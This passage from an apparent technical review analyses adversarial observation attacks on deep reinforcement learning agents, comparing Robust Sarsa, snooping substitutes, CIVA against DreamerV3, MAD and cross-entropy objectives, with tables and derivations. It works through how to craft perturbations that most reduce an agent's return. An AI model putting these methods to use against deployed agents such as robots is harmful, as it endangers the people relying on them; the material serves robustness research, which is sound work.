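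An attacker who distrusts a defended agent's action-values can compute the perturbation on a different network. Korkmaz (2024), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied perturbations computed on ordinary double DQNs to agents with Zhang and colleagues' defence. The perturbations' impact, apparently on the same scale from 0 to 1, was 1.0 in Pong, 0.758 in BankHeist and 0.397 in RoadRunner. Gaussian noise had an impact of at most 0.061. The Pong result is consistent with the guarantee, which covers one agent and one budget, because either the perturbations were larger or the agent was different.

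Accurate action-values can't fully explain this damage. When Korkmaz used an ordinary agent from a different game, the impact was still 0.659 in Pong and 0.241 in BankHeist, and in RoadRunner it rose to 0.546. A network trained on another game has no information about which actions are worst in this one. The perturbations probably worked by disrupting visual features the networks share, which changes many actions without selecting the most harmful ones.

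The gradients an attacker follows may also vary more from state to state in defended agents. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured how sharply a cost computed from the policy changed with the observation in each state. In RoadRunner and Freeway, this sensitivity varied much more for adversarially trained agents than for ordinary ones, so a defended agent might be easy to attack in some states and hard to attack in others.

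### Three ways a critic can fail

The attacker follows the critic's gradient when the agent has continuous actions. Zhang and colleagues name three faults in a critic that can make this attack fail.

The critic may be poorly learned. If it wrongly assigns a lower value to more throttle, the attacker will increase the throttle and may improve the agent's driving.

The critic's estimate may also change too much when the action changes slightly. Suppose the true value of an action a between 0 and 1 is 10 − 2a, and the agent normally chooses 0.5, which is worth 9. Suppose also that the critic has learned a narrow dip at 0.48, where its estimate is 3 too low. The attacker moves the action to 0.48 and expects a value of 6.04, but the true value is 9.04, slightly more than that of the original action. Raising the action to 0.6 would have lowered the true value to 8.8.

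Finally, the critic's gradient may not give a useful direction, even when its estimates are accurate. For example, a critic might equal the same true value plus a ripple of 0.01 × sin(1000a). Its estimates are never off by more than 0.01. But the ripple's slope varies between −10 and +10, while the true slope is −2, so the critic's slope varies between −12 and +8 and often has the wrong sign. The 2e bound applies to an attacker that finds the lowest estimate, which an attacker that follows local slopes may never reach.

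The victim may also have no action-value critic, either because it is a PPO agent or because its developers left the critic out of the deployed system.

### The Robust Sarsa attack

Zhang and colleagues deal with these problems by training a new critic for the attack. The victim's policy is fixed, which makes the task easier than the one the original critic faced, because that critic had to track a policy that kept changing. Their Robust Sarsa attack works as follows:

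1. Run the victim without attacking it. At each step, record the state s, action a, reward r, next state s′ and next action a′. The name Sarsa comes from these five letters.
2. Train a new network Q to reduce the squared error (r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))². Because a′ is the action that the victim really took, the network learns the value of the victim's own behaviour, Qπ, and not the value of optimal play.
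3. During this training, also penalise sharp changes. The penalty is λ times the largest value of (Q(s,â) − Q(s,a))² for any action â close to a, for example within 0.05 when actions range from 0 to 1. This range starts at zero and widens as training goes on.
4. Attack with the finished network by changing the observation x in small steps that lower Q(s, π(x)), with s held fixed.

Finding the largest change in step 3 is hard, so the researchers use convex relaxation to calculate an upper limit on the network's output over a range of inputs. Training then lowers this limit. Step 4 omits the misleading slope in Pattanaik and colleagues' DDPG attack, and Zhang and colleagues found that this correction made critic-based attacks more successful.

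Along the true slope of −2, changing the action by 0.05 changes the value by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the penalty before multiplying by λ. The false dip adds almost 9, so training strongly favors removing it. The penalty also flattens real differences a little, and too large a λ would erase the slope the attacker needs. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the network that reduced the victim's reward the most.

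The fairest test uses DDPG agents, because they have their own action-value critics. The table shows the average reward per episode for ordinary DDPG agents on five simulated control tasks. Lower rewards mean a stronger attack.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Victim's own critic | Sarsa without the penalty | Robust Sarsa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 1487 | 1473 | 187 | 700 | 336 |
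| Hopper | 3302 | 3086 | 2504 | 1362 | 606 |
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 92 |
| Reacher | −4.37 | −8.71 | −24.35 | −24.11 | −21.74 |
| Walker2d | 1870 | 1828 | 1301 | 951 | 959 |

In InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole, attacking with the victim's own critic did no more damage than random noise. Someone who tried only that attack would have judged the agent completely robust. Retraining the critic made no difference by itself, but retraining it with the penalty let the attack cut the reward from 1000 to 92. The agent was therefore vulnerable, and the earlier attacks failed because of their proxy.

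In Ant and Reacher, attacks using the victim's own critic did more damage than Robust Sarsa. Robust Sarsa's advantage in Walker2d is weak evidence, because rewards varied by about 1,000 from episode to episode under both attacks. Robust Sarsa also got some tuning that the ordinary critic attack did not, because λ was chosen by its effect on the victim.

Results on defended DDPG agents were just as mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained one set of these agents using a gradient search for harmful perturbations. Against this set, Robust Sarsa was the stronger attack in Hopper, where it lowered the reward to 1729, compared with 2899 for the attack using the victim's own critic. The victim's critic gave the stronger attack in Walker2d (1210 compared with 2224) and InvertedPendulum (423 compared with 832). These critics may have remained useful to an attacker because the DDPG defence penalises changes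 in the actor's output and adds no penalty to the critic's loss, whereas the DQN defence acts directly on the action-values.

Robust Sarsa looks far better against PPO agents, but the critic attack in that comparison minimises the state-value of the perturbed observation, which is a different proxy. A more informative comparison is between the new critics with and without the penalty. For ordinary PPO agents, the penalty lowered the reward under attack from 2757 to 779 in Hopper and from 2225 to 914 in Walker2d. In Humanoid it made the attack weaker, and the reward rose from 716 to 1036. (The paper gives two different budgets for the same Robust Sarsa result in Hopper, 0.05 and 0.075, so that comparison may not be like for like.)

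Robust Sarsa needs rewards only to train the critic, because the loss in step 2 contains r. An attacker who can run a copy of the victim in a simulator, or watch the score for long enough, can train the critic in advance and then attack without seeing any rewards. Training the critic doesn't require the victim's weights, but step 4 does, because it uses the gradient through the policy. An attacker who never sees rewards cannot use Robust Sarsa, and has to either accept the faults in the victim's own critic or infer a reward function from the victim's behaviour, which introduces other errors. An attacker who does see rewards could train an adversary instead.

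### Attackers without access to the networks

In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich and colleagues consider an attacker that cannot read the victim's networks or practise in its environment. The attacker intercepts and alters the frames sent to the victim, and may also eavesdrop on the actions, the rewards or both. It trains a substitute network on what it observes and computes perturbations that increase the substitute's error. The researchers expect these perturbations to disturb the victim too, because networks trained on related tasks learn to rely on similar image features.

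| Signals available | Substitute and what it predicts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frames | "Psychic": the next frame | Generally weaker than the imitator, but about equal in Breakout |
| Frames and rewards | "Assessor": the discounted return from the current frame | Generally needed a larger budget for the same damage |
| Frames and actions | "Imitator": the victim's action | Strongest of the three, and comparable to the benchmark |
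| Frames, rewards and actions | Any of these, plus a model for timing the attack | Better than random timing, worse than the benchmark |

The benchmark was an attacker that could train its own agent in the victim's environment. The victims were DQN and PPO agents for Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. For each of five budgets, the researchers averaged the total reward over ten episodes with a perturbation at every step. They had found that even small random noise hurt ordinary agents badly, so they trained the victims with noise beforehand. This made any remaining damage more likely to come from the direction of the perturbation than from its presence alone.

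The most successful substitute therefore needed no rewards. It also had no estimate of which actions were harmful, so it could only make the victim abandon its usual action. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the assessor did worse because rewards in these games are sparse and variable, which makes the return hard to predict. In Seaquest, the assessor also relied less on the player's submarine than on the objects around it. But the assessor estimates a state-value, so its results don't show how well a substitute for the action-value would perform.

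The attacker with all the signals comes closer to having an action-value. It trains a second frame predictor that takes an action as input, uses it to predict the next frame for every possible action, and scores each frame with the assessor. Each action gets its own score, though the score omits the reward from the current step. Inkawhich and colleagues used the scores only to decide when to attack and took the perturbations from the imitator, so they never tried to force the action with the lowest score.

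Such an attempt would again suffer from a shortage of bad actions, and more severely. The attacker learns only from a finished agent's play, whereas the agent's own training included many mistakes and their consequences. The researchers make a similar point about the imitator and the assessor, which are trained on a single policy and so cannot learn which actions deserve credit for a later reward. The frame predictor would also have few examples of what follows a serious mistake, and the assessor would have to score positions that the victim rarely reaches.

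More thorough optimisation did not make up for the substitutes' errors. Inkawhich and colleagues also tried a multi-step method that builds up momentum in recurring directions, but it performed no better than a single gradient step. They attribute this to the extra steps tailoring the perturbation to peculiarities of the substitute that the victim doesn't share.

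## Lowering the agent's own forecast of its return

Against a PPO agent, whose critic estimates only the state-value, an attacker who doesn't want to train a new action-value network can choose the perturbation that makes the existing critic's forecast as low as possible. This may look like a minor variation on minimising the action-value, but the two objectives measure different things:

- Value of the action taken: Q̂(s, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes on seeing s+δ.
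- Perceived value: V̂(s+δ), the critic's forecast for the situation the agent appears to be in.

A low perceived value means that the perturbed observation looks like a bad situation, but the agent may still act well in the real one.

Suppose a DQN's action-values for left, staying put and right are 10, 9 and 4. The highest, 10, is the agent's forecast of its return. If a perturbation lowers all three by 3, to 7, 6 and 1, the forecast falls to 7. But left still has the highest value, so the agent goes left and loses nothing. Another perturbation might change the values to 11, 10 and 12. The forecast then rises to 12, but the agent goes right and loses 6. An attacker who minimises the forecast would choose the harmless perturbation.

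Zhang and colleagues raised this objection to attacks on the state-value but used such an attack as their "critic" baseline for PPO agents. The table shows average rewards over 50 episodes on three simulated walking and hopping tasks.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Lowest perceived value | Robust Sarsa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3168 | 2915 | 1799 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4620 | 4480 | 4589 | 914 |
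| Humanoid | 5271 | 5648 | 5495 | 1036 |

In Walker2d and Humanoid, lowering the perceived value did essentially no damage. Both agents were easy to attack by other means, so the problem was the objective or the critic. Robust Sarsa changes both by training a new critic and minimising the value of the action taken. Its smoothness penalty can't explain the whole difference, because without it, Robust Sarsa still did far more damage in both tasks than lowering the perceived value. In Hopper, however, Robust Sarsa without the penalty did less damage than lowering the perceived value.

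A false forecast can do harm by itself if someone relies on it. Developers can use a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions, to score a robot's policy before deploying it. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who alters the first image so that the model starts its predictions from the wrong situation. An unsafe policy could then receive a high score. Lowering the agent's forecast would also make sense if the attacker could change the environment itself, because the agent would then really be in a worse situation. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) presents its method of lowering a PPO critic's output as an environment attack. Neither case applies to an attacker who alters only what a trained agent observes.

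### Why a lower forecast might still change the action

The critic-induced value-subspace attack (CIVA) of Wang and colleagues minimises perceived value and still lowers the return. Its victim is DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and acts from a memory of what it has seen. This memory, the latent state, is a list of numbers that summarises the frames and actions so far. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, a benchmark of attacks on agents of this family, describe what happens at each step:

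1. An encoder compresses the new image.
2. A recurrent network combines the compressed image with the previous latent state and the last action to produce a new latent state.
3. The actor chooses an action from the latent state, and the critic forecasts the return from the same latent state.

The world model can also predict the next latent state without an image as input. During training, the actor and critic learn from imagined sequences of these predicted states.

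An attack on the critic may work because the actor and critic read the same latent state, so a perturbation that changes the critic's forecast may also change the action. This is more likely than the explanation Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest, that the attack corrupts the values that guide the agent's choices. When an agent's weights are fixed, its actor doesn't use the critic, so corrupted values can't directly change its actions.

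For example, suppose a simplified latent state has two numbers, the walker's lean and the time left in the episode. The forecast is 2 × time − 5 × lean, and the actor applies a torque of 3 × lean. The attacker can lower the forecast by 0.5 in two ways. Making the lean appear 0.1 greater adds 0.3 to the torque, which may topple the walker. Making the time left appear 0.25 shorter leaves the torque unchanged, so it doesn't affect the return.

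PPO agents for simulated robots usually have separate actor and critic networks that share only the raw observation. This may be why the objective failed on two of Zhang and colleagues' three tasks, but their agents also differed from DreamerV3 in that they processed no images and had no learned world model.

### How the attack works

DreamerV3's critic doesn't output a single number. It divides the possible returns into bins, ordered from low to high, and gives each bin a probability. CIVA minimises the expected bin index,

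v = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + K × p_K,

where p_k is the probability of bin k and K is the number of bins. With bins worth 0, 10 and 100, probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give an expected return of 53 and an index of 2.3. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give 34 and 2.0. The attacker needs only a quantity that rises and falls with the predicted return, and the index avoids large differences in scale between tasks.

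The index and the predicted return both fall whenever probability moves only from higher bins to lower ones, which is the only case Wang and colleagues' proof covers. When probability moves in both directions, one can fall while the other rises. For example, changing the probabilities of three bins from 0.5, 0 and 0.5 to 0, 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the expected return from 50 to 19 but raises the index from 2.0 to 2.1.

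The attack has an offline stage and an online stage. In the offline stage, the attacker first runs the victim without interference for 200 steps to let its latent state settle. Then, for each of 600 frames, the attacker uses eight steps of projected gradient descent to compute a perturbation that lowers v. Each image has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each perturbation is a list of 12,288 numbers.

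The attacker next applies singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding a few patterns whose mixtures reproduce a large set of data as closely as possible. The attacker keeps the 32 most important patterns, which together accounted for over 95 per cent of the variation in the 600 perturbations, measured by squared size. Wang and colleagues expected a few patterns to be enough because all the gradients pass through the same encoder and neighbouring frames look alike.

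In the online stage, the attacker builds each perturbation from these 32 fixed patterns, so it chooses only 32 weights. It starts from the previous frame's weights, takes eight gradient steps to lower v, and clips the resulting image to the budget. It then smooths the weights over time by adding three quarters of the old weight to one quarter of the new one. If a weight was 4 and the gradient steps raise it to 8, the attacker uses 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.

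### The results

Wang and colleagues tested CIVA on a simulated walker, on Pong, and on Crafter, a survival game that rewards the player for unlocking achievements. CIVA could change each colour value by up to 24/255, 24 times the budget in Zhang and colleagues' Atari experiments. The rival attacks had the same budget and access to the victim. The table shows the average reward over five episodes.

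| Attack | Aim | Walker | Pong | Crafter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 952 | 21 | 10.1 |
| MAD | Change the action distribution | 935 | 7 | 8.1 |
| UAP-RL | Change the policy with one fixed pattern for every frame | 731 | 18 | 7.1 |
| PA-AD | Lower the return with a learned adversary | 787 | 17 | 8.1 |
| Illusory | Lower the action-value and avoid detection | 795 | 16 | 8.1 |
| DAPGD | Change the action distribution, with a different measure of distance | 773 | 19 | 9.1 |
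| CIVA | Lower the perceived value | 704 | 3 | 7.1 |

CIVA did the most damage on the walker and in Pong, and tied with the fixed pattern in Crafter. The attacks began at step 200 of 1,000, so these totals include reward earned before then. If the walker earns reward at a steady rate, CIVA removed about a third of what it would have earned after step 200. In Pong, the attacked agent still finished 3 points ahead of its opponent on average.

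The attacks that changed the agent's action probabilities the most were often not the most damaging. Wang and colleagues measured this change by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In Crafter, the divergence was 1.96 for DAPGD and 0.33 for CIVA, but CIVA reduced the agent's reward by three times as much. On the walker, PA-AD changed the probabilities more than CIVA (1.35 versus 1.13) but did less damage.

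Five episodes is a small sample, and the paper doesn't report how much they varied. Every average for Pong is a whole number, and every average for Crafter ends in .10. This would be unlikely if the five episodes had differed much, so they may contain less information than five independent trials. CIVA's lead over the fixed pattern on the walker, 704 to 731, could easily be due to chance. Its lead in Pong is larger but comes from a single trained agent.

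### The critic and the reward predictor

Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of CIVA mattered by changing them, using only the walker. The last column gives the KL divergence between the agent's normal action probabilities and those under attack.

| Version | Reward | Drop | Change in policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full attack | 704 | 26.1% | 1.130 |
| No smoothing over time | 697 | 26.8% | 0.798 |
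| Critic, all pixels, no smoothing | 832 | 12.6% | 0.730 |
| Critic, 32 random patterns | 887 | 6.9% | 0.058 |
| Reward predictor in place of the critic | 906 | 4.8% | 1.054 |

The last row shows the attack built on the predicted one-step reward. Wang and colleagues used DreamerV3's reward predictor to find a new set of 32 patterns and to choose the weights online, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The attack changed the policy almost as much as the full version did, but the return fell by less than a fifth as much. The critic was therefore more effective because its gradient led to changes in behaviour that reduced the return more, rather than because it disturbed the agent more.

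The random patterns, by contrast, failed because they barely changed the policy, so the agent kept acting almost normally. These two versions suggest that the perturbation has to affect features that the actor uses and that matter for long-term reward.

### Why fewer choices did more damage

The result for the version that searched over all the pixels is harder to explain. That version lacked smoothing, so it should be compared with the 32-pattern version that also lacked it. Restricting the attacker to 32 patterns raised the drop from 12.6 to 26.8 per cent. Yet the restriction can't improve the best available value of the objective, because an attacker who can change every pixel freely can also produce any mixture of the 32 patterns that stays within the budget.

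Eight gradient steps may not have been enough to search 12,288 dimensions well. If so, the restricted attack may have reached a lower forecast even though a better perturbation existed outside its 32 patterns.

If the unrestricted attack did reach lower forecasts, the forecast must have fallen without a matching fall in return. An attacker who can change every pixel can exploit features that affect the critic but not the actor, like the time left in the simplified example. The 32 patterns recur across many frames, so they are more likely to involve features that affect both networks. Robust Sarsa's penalty on sharp changes may help for a similar reason.

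Wang and colleagues argue that the latent state averages out perturbations that change from frame to frame, whereas the effect of steady ones builds up. The fixed pattern's success on the walker fits this explanation, as does Zhang, Tan and colleagues' finding that perturbing only every fourth frame did little more damage than random noise. But the fixed pattern did poorly in Pong, and turning off CIVA's smoothing slightly increased the damage. Under the same budget, the 32 patterns altered the images more visibly than the search over all pixels did. The frames scored 0.675 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.908 for the search over all pixels.

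Knowing how far the critic's forecast fell in each version would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it. If the search over all pixels lowered the forecast more but the return less, the forecast would be a poor guide to damage when an attacker minimizes it aggressively.

### How good is the critic without the patterns?

The plain critic attack on the walker caused a drop of 12.6 per cent, smaller than the drops from three attacks that don't use the victim's critic: the fixed pattern (23.3 per cent), DAPGD (18.8) and PA-AD (17.4). It did better than MAD, which caused a drop of only 1.8 per cent. CIVA's lead therefore depends on the patterns as well as the critic. Wang and colleagues didn't build 32 patterns from an objective that simply changes the agent's actions, so their results don't show whether the critic would still do better than a rival objective that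 also had 32 patterns.

The plain attack looks better in the larger ARB4WM benchmark. Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested it on four Dreamer-type agents and 20 tasks, with 20 runs for each setting. They compared five objectives for attacks with access to every pixel, and averaged the agent's performance over a range of budgets. Lowering the critic's forecast was the most damaging objective in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task. Making the agent's actions more random came first in 28, and changing the action distribution in 12. Two objectives that disrupt the latent state or the world model's predictions came first in 4 each. These results make it unlikely that the critic is generally a weak guide for this family of agents, although the counts don't show how large the margins were.

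On one task, Zhang, Tan and colleagues also computed perturbations on one agent and tested them on the others. Attacks on the critic and attacks that made actions more random transferred best. This suggests that these attacks affect visual features common to differently trained agents, as one would expect given the shared latent state.

The comparison with rival attacks is less reliable, because Wang and colleagues wrote their own versions of them. As printed, their version of the Illusory attack has a sign error and would raise the victim's action-value. Their version of the MAD attack starts from the clean frame, where the gradient of its objective is zero, a problem that Zhang and colleagues had already pointed out for the same quantity. The reported damage shows that the code did not follow these formulas exactly, but the rival attacks may still have been weaker than the originals.

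The damage an attack does also depends on its settings. In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to choose the type, budget and number of steps of attacks on DreamerV3 agents across 46 tasks. Compared with simpler search methods, their search raised the average normalised drop in reward from 0.497 to 1.034 on Atari games and from 0.319 to 0.682 on control tasks. If better settings can double the damage, tuning each attack could easily change a ranking based on one fixed setting per attack.

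A world model also gives the attacker a way to estimate the value of the action taken. The attacker could keep a second copy of the latent state, updated only with clean frames, and use the world model to predict what would follow from the action that a perturbed frame produces. The estimate would be

Q̂(s, a′) = predicted reward + γ × V̂(predicted next latent state).

Under this objective, a perturbation that lowers the forecast but leaves the action unchanged would score nothing. The objective would also add the world model's errors to the critic's. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested it, so it is unclear whether lowering the perceived value is the best use of DreamerV3's critic or just the easiest.

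## The probability of the chosen action as a proxy

Some victim agents have no usable action-value, and an attacker who never sees rewards can't train a critic to estimate one. The attacker can use the policy's action probabilities instead. Training raised the probability of actions that led to reward, so the attacker can treat a high probability as a sign of a good action and try to lower that probability.

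*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) lists two kinds of attack that need only the policy. One kind lowers the probability of the most likely action, and the other raises the probability of the action least similar to it.

### Treating the agent's choice as the right answer

An attack on an image classifier raises the network's loss on the correct label. A video game frame has no such label because nobody has recorded the best move for it. In 2017, Huang and colleagues assumed that the trained policy performs its task well and used its most likely action a* on the clean observation as the label. *Gimitest* assumes outright that the attacked policy is optimal.

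The loss is the cross-entropy between the policy's output and a distribution that puts all its weight on a*. This reduces to

J = −log π(a*|s+δ).

J, the negative natural log of the probability the agent gives the chosen action a*, is 0.22 when that probability is 0.8 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. The attacker raises J with a single step of the fast gradient sign method and needs no information about reward.

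A DQN needs an extra step. Its policy gives the highest-valued action a probability of 1, and a slight change to the observation rarely alters that, so the gradient of J is zero. Huang and colleagues replaced the hard choice with a softmax over the action-values,

p(a) = exp(Q̂(x,a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q̂(x,b)/T),

where x is the observation and the temperature T, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the probabilities favor the best action. Only the attacker uses these probabilities. The agent itself still takes the action with the highest value.

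For left, staying put and right, with values of 10, 9 and 4, the softmax gives about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002. The slope of J with respect to the observation is then

−0.270 × slope of Q̂(left) + 0.268 × slope of Q̂(stay) + 0.002 × slope of Q̂(right).

The attack therefore works almost entirely by lowering the best action's value relative to the second-best action's. If it succeeds, the agent will probably stay put. This is the easiest change of action to cause, but the agent loses far less reward than it would by turning right. The loss also avoids a weakness of attacks on the perceived value, because a perturbation that lowers all three values by 3 leaves the softmax, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

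A temperature of 1 suits action-values that differ by a few units. But with values of 2,000, 1,800 and 800, the second-best action gets a probability below 10⁻⁸⁶. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient disappears again unless the attacker raises the temperature.

### Damage from very small perturbations

Huang and colleagues attacked agents that played Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, A3C and TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and attacked up to three of the best. Each result is the average undiscounted return over ten episodes.

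In many cases, a budget of ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. Brightness in these experiments runs from 0 to 1, and an ordinary image file stores it in 256 levels about 0.004 apart, so saving the perturbed frame to one would erase the perturbation. An attacker with this budget has to alter the numbers that enter the network, because changes to the picture on a screen would be too coarse.

All three kinds of agent were vulnerable, DQN agents most of all, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the sum of all the changes. At ε = 0.001 the limit is about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 pixels from black to white. This attack did more damage than spreading the same ε evenly. In one Pong frame, it added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real one.

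These experiments varied the game, the training algorithm and the type of budget, but always used the same objective. They are good evidence that lowering the probability of the most likely action lowers the return, but they can't show whether another objective would have lowered it further.

Zhang and colleagues also treated a DQN's preferred action as the correct label in their Atari attacks, with a budget of 1/255 per pixel. The average score of ordinary double DQNs fell from 21 to −21 in Pong, from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. The attacked scores in Pong and Freeway are the lowest possible, so a better proxy could not have lowered them further at this budget.

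### Two strengths of the assumption

*Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) describes the basic assumption behind attacks of this kind as the belief that a misguided choice of action will reduce the reward. The assumption comes in two strengths:

- **The top action is the best one.** No action has a higher Qπ(s,a) than the one the policy finds likeliest.
- **The whole ordering agrees.** Whenever the policy gives one action a higher probability than another, that action is also worth more.

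For an agent that always takes its most likely action, the weaker version is enough to justify the loss function used by Huang and colleagues. Changing the action then cannot raise the value, but the attacker cannot control how much, if at all, it falls.

If the agent samples its actions from its policy, lowering the probability of the best action can raise the expected value, even when the policy ranks the actions correctly. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, for an expected value of 8.25. A perturbation that changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.5 and 0 lowers the probability of the best action but raises the expected value to 9.5. This can happen because the attacker's loss doesn't account for which other actions become more likely.

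An attack that pushes the agent toward its least likely action needs the stronger version of the assumption, at least for the lowest-ranked actions. If the top action is the best but the others are out of order, the attack may force an action that is nearly as good. It still can't help a deterministic agent, which already takes the best action.

The MAD attack (maximal action difference), also from Zhang and colleagues, maximises the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed policies:

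Σₐ π(a|s) · log[π(a|s) / π(a|s+δ)].

When the clean policy is nearly certain of a*, only that action's term matters, and the sum is close to −log π(a*|s+δ). MAD is then almost the same as Huang and colleagues' attack and relies on the same weaker assumption.

Zhang and colleagues justified MAD with a theorem that limits the damage any attack can do. The loss of return is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance, which is the share of probability that a perturbation moves from some actions to others. The constant is

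2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] × the largest possible reward.

The theorem guarantees that a small change in the policy does little damage, but a large change may also do little. The limit it sets is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is 19,802, while the return can't fall by more than 200. Once more than about 1 per cent of the probability has moved, the limit is higher than the largest possible fall.

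When continuous actions are drawn from a normal distribution with fixed variance, the KL divergence depends only on the squared distance between the clean and perturbed mean actions, divided by the variance. Raising or lowering the throttle by the same amount therefore gives the same divergence, even if one change is harmless and the other causes a crash.

MAD did less damage to PPO agents than Robust Sarsa, as one would expect from an attack that controls the size of the change in the agent's action but ignores its direction. It lowered the average reward to 1,505 in Hopper and 1,140 in Humanoid. In Walker2d, where Robust Sarsa was very effective, MAD left the reward at 4,469 and was no better than random noise. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, also found MAD weaker than Robust Sarsa on their own PPO agents. In Ant, for example, MAD lowered the reward from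 5,687 to 1,759, and Robust Sarsa to 268. An attacker who can see rewards long enough to train a critic gains a lot from knowing which direction is harmful.

### Recovering the values from the probabilities

Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, starts from the objective used with action-values, the expected value of the action taken under attack:

Σₐ π(a|s+δ) · Qπ(s,a).

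Wang then argues that if the policy is optimal in a particular sense, the attacker can minimise this sum without knowing Qπ.

The argument relies on entropy, H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which measures how undecided the policy is. It is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. Suppose that in state s the policy has the highest expected value of any policy with entropy of at least C:

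maximise Σₐ π(a|s) · Qπ(s,a), subject to Σₐ π(a|s) = 1 and H ≥ C.

The entropy condition is essential because, without it, the best policy would give the best action a probability of 1 and every other action a probability of 0, so the probabilities would not rank the other actions.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each condition a multiplier, here λ for the sum of the probabilities and μ for the entropy. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every probability is zero:

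Qπ(s,a) − λ − μ(log π(a|s) + 1) = 0.

If μ were zero, every action would have the same value, λ, which Wang rules out because actions differ in value. With μ positive, solving for the probability gives the softmax relation

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Qπ(s,a)/μ),

and solving for the value gives

Qπ(s,a) = μ log π(a|s) + c,

where c is the same for every action in the state. Putting this into the attacker's objective gives

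Σₐ π(a|s+δ) · Qπ(s,a) = μ Σₐ π(a|s+δ) · log π(a|s) + c.

The constant c comes out of the sum unchanged because the perturbed probabilities add up to 1. Neither c nor the positive factor μ affects which perturbation gives the lowest total. The attacker can therefore ignore both and maximise

−Σₐ π(a|s+δ) · log π(a|s),

which is the cross-entropy of the perturbed policy and the clean one. The clean log-probabilities have taken the place of the action-values.

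When the values are 10, 9 and 4 and μ = 1, the probabilities are again 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002, and their logarithms are −0.315, −1.315 and −6.315. Adding 10.315 to each logarithm gives back 10, 9 and 4. The clean policy has an expected value of 9.72. The table shows three perturbations an attacker might choose from.

| Perturbed probabilities (left, stay, right) | Expected value | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
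| 0.10, 0.90, 0 | 9.10 | 1.22 |
| 0.30, 0.55, 0.15 | 8.55 | 1.77 |
| 0.80, 0, 0.20 | 8.80 | 1.52 |

An attacker who lowers the probability of the most likely action picks the top row, which does the least damage. An attacker who raises the probability of the least likely action picks the bottom row. Because the cross-entropy gives partial credit for moving probability to the second-best action and more credit for moving it to the worst, an attacker who uses it picks the middle row, which has the lowest expected value.

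For a stochastic agent, the full cross-entropy is a suitable proxy only if the probabilities rank actions in the same order as their values and the gaps between log-probabilities are proportional to the gaps between values. For a deterministic agent, the correct order is enough, because the attacker only has to find the reachable action with the lowest clean probability.

MAD's formula is similar but swaps the roles of the two policies, weighting by the clean probabilities and taking the logarithm of the perturbed ones. It therefore mostly measures how unlikely the agent's originally preferred action has become. For a Gaussian policy with fixed variance, the two objectives are the same, so Wang's attack, like MAD, ignores the direction in which the action shifts.

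Wang describes the attack as certain to make the agent take the worst action, but this holds only if some perturbation within the budget produces that action and the gradient search finds it. The theorem establishes only that the cross-entropy and the expected value have the same best perturbation within the budget.

### How an agent might come to satisfy the relation

O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, had already derived the softmax relation from the way agents train. Policy-gradient algorithms often add a bonus of α times the entropy, so that the agent keeps trying different actions. When training reaches a point where its updates no longer change the policy, and the policy stores a separate probability for every state and action, the advantage of each action is

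Aπ(s,a) = α(log π(a|s) + H).

In the example, with α = 1, the entropy is 0.594, so the advantage of left is −0.315 + 0.594 = 0.28. This matches 10 − 9.72.

Wang's μ can differ from state to state, whereas α is a single number set by the developer. An attacker who knows α can convert probabilities into units of reward. Huang and colleagues trained their A3C agents with α = 0.01. If the relation held exactly for those agents, an action 100 times less likely than another would be worth only 0.01 × log 100 ≈ 0.046 less. The conversion matters when comparing states, but not when choosing a perturbation within one state.

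The policy need not be optimal either. *Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that the relation holds wherever the gradient of the entropy-regularised objective is zero, which may be at several points. An agent that converged to a mediocre policy could still rank its actions correctly by their value under that policy, which is the value used in the attacker's objective.

Some algorithms penalise distance from a reference policy instead of rewarding entropy. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) derives the corresponding relation, in which the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's is the exponential of the advantage divided by a temperature. Suppose the reference policy gives two equally valuable actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The best policy under this penalty gives them the same probabilities. An attacker who reads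 the raw probabilities would conclude that the rarer action is much worse, but dividing by the reference probabilities would correct the mistake.

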